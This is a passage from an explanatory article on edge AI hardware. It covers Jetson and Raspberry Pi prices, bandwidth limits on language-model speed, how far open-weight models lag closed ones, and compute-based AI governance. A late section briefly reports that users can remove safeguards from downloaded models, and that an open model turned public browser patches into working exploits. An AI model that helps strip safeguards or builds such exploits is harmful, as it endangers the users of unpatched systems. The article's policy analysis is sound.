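| AGX Orin, 64 GB | $1,400 | $21.88 |

The price of the 4-gigabyte Orin Nano rose by more than that of the 8-gigabyte version, which memory costs alone cannot explain. NVIDIA may also have wanted to increase its margins or steer customers towards particular modules.

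### Modules retired early

The shortage has also shortened the life of some older products. Connect Tech, which builds equipment around Jetson modules, told customers in *PCN #: CTIU-00115 / CTIU-00116* that NVIDIA was speeding up the retirement of the TX2 NX, TX2i, AGX Xavier and Xavier NX because LPDDR4, the older type of memory they use, was scarce and expensive. Some manufacturers still make LPDDR4, but demand for it remains high, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Discontinues Older Jetson Modules With LPDDR4 Memory*.

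Connect Tech took its last orders on 1 July 2026 and will make its last shipments by 15 July 2027. Customers cannot cancel these orders or return the modules. In its *Jetson Product Lifecycle*, NVIDIA had promised the 8-gigabyte Xavier NX until January 2028 and the industrial version of the AGX Xavier until July 2031. The last shipments will come about six months before the first date and four years before the second. NVIDIA had earlier extended the availability of the 16-gigabyte Xavier NX by two years, to the start of 2028, because demand was growing.

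A manufacturer that chose the industrial module for its long availability now has to buy a large stock or redesign its product. The original Nano module is not on Connect Tech's list, but NVIDIA already planned to stop offering it in January 2027.

### More arithmetic per dollar

By NVIDIA's figures for 16-bit floating-point numbers, the Orin Nano Super is 36 times as fast as the 2019 Nano, with 17,000 GFLOPS (17 trillion operations per second) against 472. NVIDIA advertises the new board at 67 TOPS, which is 142 times the Nano's figure but isn't comparable with it. The 67 TOPS figure is for 8-bit integers and applies only when half of a model's weights are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Without that pattern, the 8-bit figure is 33 TOPS.

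The table uses 16-bit speeds throughout. The last column divides memory bandwidth by price.

| Kit | Price | Peak GFLOPS | Price per 1,000 GFLOPS | Price per gigabyte of memory | Bandwidth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, 2019 | $99 | 472 | $210 | $25 | 259 MB/s |
| Nano 2GB, 2020 | $59 | 472 | $125 | $30 | 434 MB/s |
| Orin Nano, 2023 | $499 | 10,000 | $50 | $62 | 136 MB/s |
| Orin Nano Super, December 2024 | $249 | 17,000 | $15 | $31 | 410 MB/s |
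| Orin Nano Super, July 2026 | $399 | 17,000 | $23 | $50 | 256 MB/s |

Between 2019 and 2026, the price of NVIDIA's cheapest kit quadrupled, while the price per unit of peak computing performance fell by almost 90%. Since December 2024, however, both have risen by 60%.

The first Nano's main attraction was its low starting price, which is no longer available. A school that could afford four Nano kits in 2019 can now afford one kit.

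Memory has not become cheaper in the same way. Per dollar, the $399 kit provides almost the same memory bandwidth as the first Nano and half the memory capacity.

Some buyers are considering alternatives to Jetson. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a discussion on a forum for robot builders, one contributor wrote that the new prices made Jetson unaffordable for students and hobbyists. Others suggested small PCs or boards with Rockchip's RK3588 chip, which start at about $200 with 8 gigabytes of memory. Neither option can run programs written for NVIDIA's CUDA software without changes, and one user warned that Rockchip's tools were immature. Another wrote that a buyer could absorb the price rise for one robot but not for two hundred. At the new list price, 200 of the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano modules would cost $20,000 more than before.

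### The speed limit for language models

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. To choose each token, the chip normally has to go through all of the model's weights once. A language model that is writing a single answer does not reuse its weights within a token, as MobileNetV2 does within an image. Its speed therefore has a simple upper limit:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the weights}}$$

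A model with 3 billion weights takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and the board must read all of the weights to generate each token. The 2019 Nano can read 25.6 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 17 tokens per second. The Orin Nano Super can read 102 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to 68 tokens per second.

More arithmetic units would not raise these limits. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) reports that the Orin Nano Super can do about 23 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. At 4 bits per weight, a byte holds two weights, and each needs one multiplication and one addition. The chip therefore does four operations for each byte it reads, so it can use at most about 18% of its arithmetic capacity when generating text.

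The chip can read a question faster than it can write an answer, because it can process many of the question's tokens in one pass through the weights. *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model* (2025) reports 546 tokens per second for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on an Orin Nano's graphics processor. That is about three times the limit for writing, even with 4-bit weights. The model could reach this speed because it only had to choose between endings that were already written.

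#### Measured speeds

NVIDIA measured 43.1 tokens per second on the Orin Nano Super for Llama 3.2 3B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 3 billion weights. This is 63% of the theoretical limit. Before the December 2024 software update, the same hardware had a memory bandwidth of 68 gigabytes per second and generated 27.7 tokens per second, which was 61% of the lower theoretical limit at that bandwidth.

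The update is a good test of the theory because it increased bandwidth by 50% but the graphics processor's clock speed by 63%. The seven language models in NVIDIA's tests became 50% faster on average, the same as the increase in bandwidth. Seven image models became 59% faster, closer to the increase in clock speed.

These are results for several boards, with all the Orin Nano Super figures from NVIDIA:

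| Board | Model size, in weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano (2019) | 1 billion | 5.9 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 1 billion or more | usually under 5 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 1 to 1.5 billion | 5 to 15 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 3 billion | 2 to 5 |
| Orin Nano Super | 1.7 billion | 64.5 |
| Orin Nano Super | 3 billion | 43.1 |
| Orin Nano Super | 8 billion | 19.1 |

The Raspberry Pi figures come from *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (2025), and the Nano figure comes from kreier's *llama.cpp with CUDA support on a Jetson Nano*. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the Nano generates text roughly as fast as many people read.

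The Nano falls much further short of its limit than the Orin Nano Super does. The model kreier used takes up 0.8 gigabytes, which gives a limit of 32 tokens per second, and the board reached less than a fifth of that. Part of the reason may be that the memory is slower in practice than its rated speed. kreier's *Jetson Nano Developer Kit A02 4GB* reports only 6.8 gigabytes per second in a simple test with the main processor, although the graphics processor may be able to read faster. Software also contributes to the gap. Between the end of 2023 and April 2025, new versions of llama.cpp, a popular free program for running language models, made TinyLlama 59% faster on the Nano's graphics processor.

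If the Nano used the same share of its bandwidth on a 3-billion-weight model, it would generate about three tokens per second. The Orin Nano Super would then be 14 times as fast for four times the price. So buyers who can spend $399 get more speed for their money than the bandwidth figures suggest.

Setting up the Nano to run these models takes patience. NVIDIA's official software for it is still based on a 2018 version of the Ubuntu operating system. To use the graphics processor, kreier had to edit six files and spend about three hours building a suitable compiler and another 85 minutes building llama.cpp, though he later published a ready-made version. *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising* (2025), a comparison of language models on small boards, left out the original Nano and the Pi 4 because they either ran out of memory in many experiments or were too slow.

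The $59 Nano has an even tighter memory limit. Egor (2025), in *Reviving Jetson Nano to run some LLMs*, found that about 1.7 of its 2 gigabytes were free. Models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights generated 8 to 2.5 tokens per second. Using the graphics processor barely improved this speed, but it cut the wait for the first token to 1.2 to 3 seconds. These results fit the usual account, although Egor's explanation mixes up which stage depends on memory and which on arithmetic. When a model did not fit in memory, the board moved data to its memory card, which even at best is about 200 times slower than main memory.

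NVIDIA's figures for the Orin Nano Super may also be higher than an ordinary user would get. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) reports about 9 tokens per second for models with 1.5 billion weights on a Jetson Orin board's graphics processor. NVIDIA got 64.5 from a slightly larger model, using 4-bit weights and software tuned for speed. As with the vision tests of 2019, much of the difference probably comes from software and settings.

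#### Ways round the limit

A language model can generate text faster by guessing several tokens ahead and checking all the guesses in one pass through its weights, because each correct guess saves a pass. In *Llama.cpp MTP Lifted LLM Performance of Jetson Orin*, a developer used this method on an Orin NX, the next module up from the Orin Nano. It raised the speed of Gemma 4 E4B, an open-weight model from Google, from about 13 to 18 tokens per second. Jetson AI Lab's *Gemma 4 on Jetson* gives settings for running the same model on the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano, where it can answer questions about pictures and transcribe speech.

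Some newer models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the memory bandwidth they need but not the amount of memory. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion at a time, so at 4 bits the chip reads only about 1.5 gigabytes per token. It could generate text about as fast as a much smaller model. But the board still has to store all 30 billion weights, which take up 15 gigabytes, almost twice the Orin Nano Super's memory. JetsonHacks reports that the model runs on the AGX Orin and AGX Thor, whose kits now cost $3,499 and $5,499.

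### Accelerators for the Raspberry Pi

Raspberry Pi sells add-on accelerators for the Pi 5 under the name AI HAT+. The version for language models uses the Hailo-10H chip, which has its own memory. Without that memory, it would have the same problem as Google's Edge TPU, because the Pi would have to send it the model's weights for every token. According to *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), the connection between the Pi 5 and the accelerator carries about 400 megabytes per second in practice. A model with 1.5 billion weights takes up 0.75 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so each transfer would take almost two seconds.

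With the weights already in the accelerator's memory, only small amounts of data have to move to and from the accelerator. *LLM Inference at the Edge* reports energy and power figures that work out to 6.9 tokens per second, after about 12 seconds to load the model the first time. The study concludes that memory bandwidth, not the TOPS rating, is the main limit on the accelerator's speed.

The speedup over a Pi 5 alone is less clear. *Cloud to Edge* measured 0.3 tokens per second on the plain Pi for one model with 1.5 billion weights and more than 6 with the accelerator, a twentyfold improvement. But the evaluation of single-board computers found that a plain Pi 5 could run models of that size at 5 to 15 tokens per second. If the second result is typical, the accelerator makes text generation little or no faster, although it frees the main processor for other work.

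The accelerator may save energy, but the measurements differ here too. *LLM Inference at the Edge* gives 0.27 joules per token and an average of 1.87 watts for the Pi and accelerator together. *Cloud to Edge* reports 0.88 joules per token for the same combination, which implies about 6 watts. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports between 0.43 and 1.96 joules in its main tests of a Pi 5, which covered text and image models with and without an accelerator. The 1.87-watt figure is probably too low for a complete computer.

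### The Jetson Orin Nano 2

NVIDIA's next entry-level board, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, is due in the first half of 2027 with 78 TOPS and 8 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA says it will run models up to twice as fast as the Orin Nano Super, or use 40% less power at the same speed.

The advertised TOPS rise by only 16%, from 67 to 78, so most of the promised improvement must come from other changes. NVIDIA mentions better circuits for neural-network arithmetic and higher memory bandwidth, but its announcement gives no bandwidth figure. Doubling the limit on text-generation speed would require about 204 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

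The new board will not hold larger models than its predecessor, because it has the same amount of memory. NVIDIA has not announced a price. If the board really is twice as fast, a kit would have to cost less than $498 to offer more speed per dollar than the Orin Nano Super did at $249.

### Will prices fall again?

Upton calls the shortage "difficult but ultimately temporary" and has promised to reverse the increases when memory becomes cheaper. Raspberry Pi has cut a price before, lowering the 2-gigabyte Pi 4 from $45 to $35 after its launch. NVIDIA also halved the price of the Orin Nano kit in 2024. High prices give memory manufacturers a reason to produce more, although new factories take years to build.

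However, Sneddon's price history shows no reduction between the 2021 increase to $45 and the next increase in February 2026. Raspberry Pi also has an interest in reassuring customers who might otherwise switch products. In April 2026 it held the price of its 2-gigabyte boards, but by October Upton described this as unsustainable. James wrote in December that the increases might not reverse soon.

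The early retirements suggest that older boards, at least, will not become cheap again. A company that expected plentiful LPDDR4 within a year or two would have less reason to stop selling modules it had promised to sell until 2028 or later. NVIDIA does not appear to have promised to lower its prices, and because it never gave a reason for the July increases, it would not be obliged to reverse them if memory became cheaper.

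## How capable can AI outside data centres become, and can rules reach it?

Abilities that first appear in the largest AI models have tended to reach much smaller ones within a year or two. By early 2026, a model that fits on one good graphics card scored about as well on standard tests as the best data-centre models of a year earlier. Models that fit on a $399 board are further behind, and how far depends heavily on the test.

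### From the data centre to a graphics card

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in August 2025 that the best models' performance becomes available on a single consumer graphics card, the kind people buy for gaming, after 6 to 12 months on average. The best such card at the time, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, had 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500.

The researchers first worked out the largest model the card could hold. At about 4 bits per weight, they allowed 0.54 bytes for each one. They set aside 6.6 gibibytes for the cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results for the text it has read and written so far, and 2 gibibytes for other software. The card's 32 gigabytes equal 29.8 gibibytes, so the limit is

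$$\frac{(29.8 - 6.6 - 2.0) \times 1.07 \text{ billion bytes}}{0.54 \text{ bytes per weight}} \approx 42 \text{ billion weights}$$

which they rounded down to 40 billion. They then collected test scores for the best open-weight models below the limit and for the best models of any size, fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time, and measured how many months apart the lines were.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
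|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combined score that includes the next two tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this, since its users ask whatever they like.

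The size limit also assumes fairly short texts. Some models generate long reasoning before the final answer and produce 20,000 tokens on average, which increases the cache to about 15 gibibytes. The same card then has room for only about 25 billion weights.

Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated the estimate for consumer cards since, but its 2026 data allow a rough check. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. On this index, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-weight model released in February 2026, scores 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had set a record of 144.6 eleven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of the original estimate, but it is very uncertain because the small model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, and the record has recently risen by only 14 points a year.

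### Three levels of hardware

The table gives an example of a recent open-weight model for each level, with sizes calculated at 0.54 bytes per weight. The two scores are for versions that Alibaba hosts, so a compressed copy on someone's own machine might score slightly lower.

| Hardware | Memory | Price | Model that fits | Size of weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | $399 | Gemma 4 E4B | under 8 GB | no figure |
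| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | under $2,500 in 2025 | Qwen 3.5, 35 billion weights | 19 GB | 144.9 |
| Server with eight RTX 5090s | 256 GB | about $20,000 for the cards | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion weights | 214 GB | 146.1 |

There is little evidence about how capable models that fit on a board are. Tunguz, a technology investor, wrote that Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024, after a delay of 23 months. He based the comparison on one set of short programming problems.

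Results for another small model show how much the choice of test matters. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025, has 4.2 billion weights and would take up a little over 2 gigabytes. In Epoch AI's data for the consumer-card study, it answered 61% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, close to the 50% that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 20 months earlier. The lag for a board is therefore probably one to two years and could be longer for work that depends on knowing many facts.

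Moving from one card to eight appears to help little, because the larger Qwen model scores barely a point more than the smaller one. Stronger open models exist, but they need more memory. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 151.6. Models in the Kimi K2 series have about a trillion weights, which take up 540 gigabytes at this compression and would fill 17 of these cards. A small company could still run such a model on a server with larger data-centre chips.

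Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size were only four months behind the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming and other practical tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

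### NVIDIA's claim about small models

When NVIDIA announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2 in August 2026, Deepu Talla said that "small and medium frontier models" had reached the accuracy of the previous year's largest models. The announcement gave no data and did not define "medium".

The 35-billion-weight Qwen model had caught up with some of the largest models of 2025 on Epoch AI's index. It matches Claude Opus 4.1, which scores 144.7 and was Anthropic's largest model when it came out in August 2025. But it is five points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, from the same month, and almost nine behind GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

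Small models also had six more months to improve before Talla spoke. If they gained 14 points a year, as the best models did, the leading small model of August 2026 would have scored about 152, above GPT-5 but below GPT-5.2. The claim is therefore plausible for models that run on a graphics card, if "last year" means twelve months earlier.

However, it is misleading as a description of the product, because the Qwen model's weights take up 19 gigabytes and the Orin Nano 2 has 8 gigabytes of memory.

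### Why the lag may shrink or grow

One reason to expect a shorter lag is distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI's data include an example. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B answered 47% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model of the same design and size on answers from R1, its much larger reasoning model, and in January 2025 the result scored 62% while needing no more memory than Alibaba's model.

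Training methods are also improving. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls about sixfold each year. On LM Arena, models that run on consumer graphics cards gained 125 points a year while the best models gained 80, so the gap on that test was closing.

The price of using a model to reach a given score on several difficult tests has also fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Some of that drop came from economic forces such as competition, which do not help people who run models on their own hardware. The study also found that much of the progress on advanced tests required more expensive models, which suggests new abilities may keep appearing first where people can pay for a lot of computation.

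Tasks that need many long runs are particularly hard for small devices. An Orin Nano Super generates 19 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model, so a 20,000-token answer takes over 17 minutes. If a problem needs a thousand such attempts, one board would take 12 days to run them one after another, while a data centre can run them at the same time. Epoch AI found that reasoning models' answers were getting five times longer each year, much faster than memory bandwidth on small boards has grown.

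Tests of hacking ability give some support to this concern. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with closed models. GLM-5.2 was about as good as a closed model released four months earlier on narrow tasks, and as one released seven months earlier on longer exercises. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models were catching up. CAISI, the equivalent American body, still found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

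Expensive memory could leave people with small budgets further behind, whatever happens to the models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than data centres' capacity to supply them. If so, data-centre owners will probably keep buying large quantities of memory.

People who run models locally also depend on companies publishing the weights of their best models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an online service. If other developers made the same choice, local models could fall further behind the best ones, even as small models became easier to build.

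### Governing AI through computing power

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why governments that want to oversee powerful AI are interested in chips. Training a leading model is difficult to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Governments can also withhold chips more easily than published algorithms, which can be copied at almost no cost. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.

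The supply also depends on very few companies. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML built the machines TSMC needed to make them. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 were as large as the type used to train GPT-4.

Small boards have almost none of these features. A Jetson in a greenhouse draws less power than an incandescent bulb, and nobody outside can tell whether it is counting tomatoes or running a language model. Sastry and colleagues accept that their approach works less well for small deployments, especially when anyone can download the model's weights. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from such rules, and list threats to personal privacy among the risks of rules that go too far.

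#### Training thresholds

Some laws apply to models that took more than a certain amount of computation to train. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. An Orin Nano Super at its peak of 17 trillion operations per second would need about 18,600 years to do that many. The threshold creates duties for the developer of a large model but not for someone who only runs one.

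The threshold also misses some capable models that people can download. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train in 2023, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$. That puts GPT-4 above the threshold and Kimi K2.5 below it, yet Kimi K2.5 scores at least 22 points higher on the index. A threshold set in 2024 will miss a growing number of capable models as training methods improve, unless lawmakers lower it.

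#### The US rule of November 2026

American export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The 2019 Jetson Nano has a TPP of about 8, and the Orin Nano Super about 270. The journalist Walton reports that the limit for selling a chip to China without a licence was 4,800 from November 2023.

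Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. US authorities had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exception. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

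According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Federal Register (2026) describes a class of chips rated below 21,000 TPP that includes NVIDIA's H200. Reaching the threshold would take at least 572 of these chips, or about 44,000 Orin Nano Supers. The boards would cost over $17 million and would be a poor substitute, because they lack the fast connections between chips that large models need.

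The rule also formally removed an export control category for the weights of certain AI models. The government had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce this control.

The RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, exceeds American export limits, so NVIDIA cannot freely sell it in China, according to SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*. NVIDIA designed a slower version, the 5090D V2, to comply. Chinese AI companies used it as a substitute for data-centre chips until China itself stopped granting import permits in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. These controls affect who can buy a powerful card, but not what an owner in another country does with it.

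The November rule could still affect board owners indirectly. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, made most of the leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's table. If they lose access to rented chips, they may release new models more slowly, although models people have already downloaded will keep working.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

A company that runs its model in its own data centre can record requests, refuse some of them, close a customer's account or replace the model overnight. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Sastry and colleagues note that a small amount of extra training can make a model less safe.

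Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. If a criminal used a closed model this way, its provider could at least notice and close the account, but Z.ai cannot take GLM-5.3 back because its weights are public.

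A common reply is that the most powerful systems will stay in data centres. Sastry and colleagues do not expect chips in phones and similar devices to be suitable for running the most powerful models, and they doubt that any one person or group could control most of these devices.

This is reassuring about the most advanced current abilities, but an ability can stay dangerous long after better models exist. AISI reports that two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. According to Epoch AI's list, open models lag closed ones in this field by six to seven months. On that basis, open models would reach the same level around the end of 2026, and one that fits on a graphics card might do so some time in 2027. The lag gives software companies and hospitals time to repair their systems. Rules on data centres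 could help governments see such abilities coming, but would not keep them off private computers indefinitely.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the article replied that hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as criminals can. The critic's point seems stronger for organisations with old equipment and few technical staff, because a free model does little to help them.

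Local models also have benefits that a strict rule would put at risk. A doctor or lawyer can use one without sending confidential files to another company. Users can adapt the model to their own needs, and no provider can raise its price, withdraw it or cut off their access. These advantages matter more if a handful of companies control the best systems. Users still depend on others to make the chips and publish the weights, though, and a maker can lose interest in its product, as happened with Coral.

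### Rules on use and on products

Most industries have rules about what manufacturers may sell and what people may do with the products. Such rules can apply to AI wherever the model runs. If a delivery drone injures someone, a court can hold the operator or manufacturer responsible whether the neural network ran on board or in a data centre. A law against identifying shoppers by their faces without consent would cover a $399 board as well as a cloud service.

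Product rules work best when a known company sells many identical devices. A regulator can test one home robot and order the maker to fix every unit of that model. A hobbyist who builds a single robot from a Jetson and a downloaded AI model may not have sold it to anyone, so only the rules on use would apply.

Rules on use are harder to enforce when a model runs locally, because there may be no provider with records to inspect. The problem is manageable for a shop camera, because customers can see the camera and complain, and an inspector can visit. Someone who writes attack software at home is far harder to find, and the police may learn of it only after the damage is done.

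Sastry and colleagues expect any system for governing the most advanced AI to include rules on deployment. They argue that these rules cannot prevent the worst harms alone, so governments also need to regulate development. Authorities could not reliably find every copy of a model, and one copy could be enough if it helped someone design a dangerous virus. But Sastry and colleagues want controls on computing power only for risks serious enough to justify acting before anyone has done harm, which would exclude nearly everything people do with small boards.

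The developer of an open-weight model has its last chance to prevent misuse before it publishes the weights. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, including after removing the safeguards as a user might, and keep the weights private if the results are bad. In 2026, the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models. The Next Web reported that, as of August, the framework did not cover open models.
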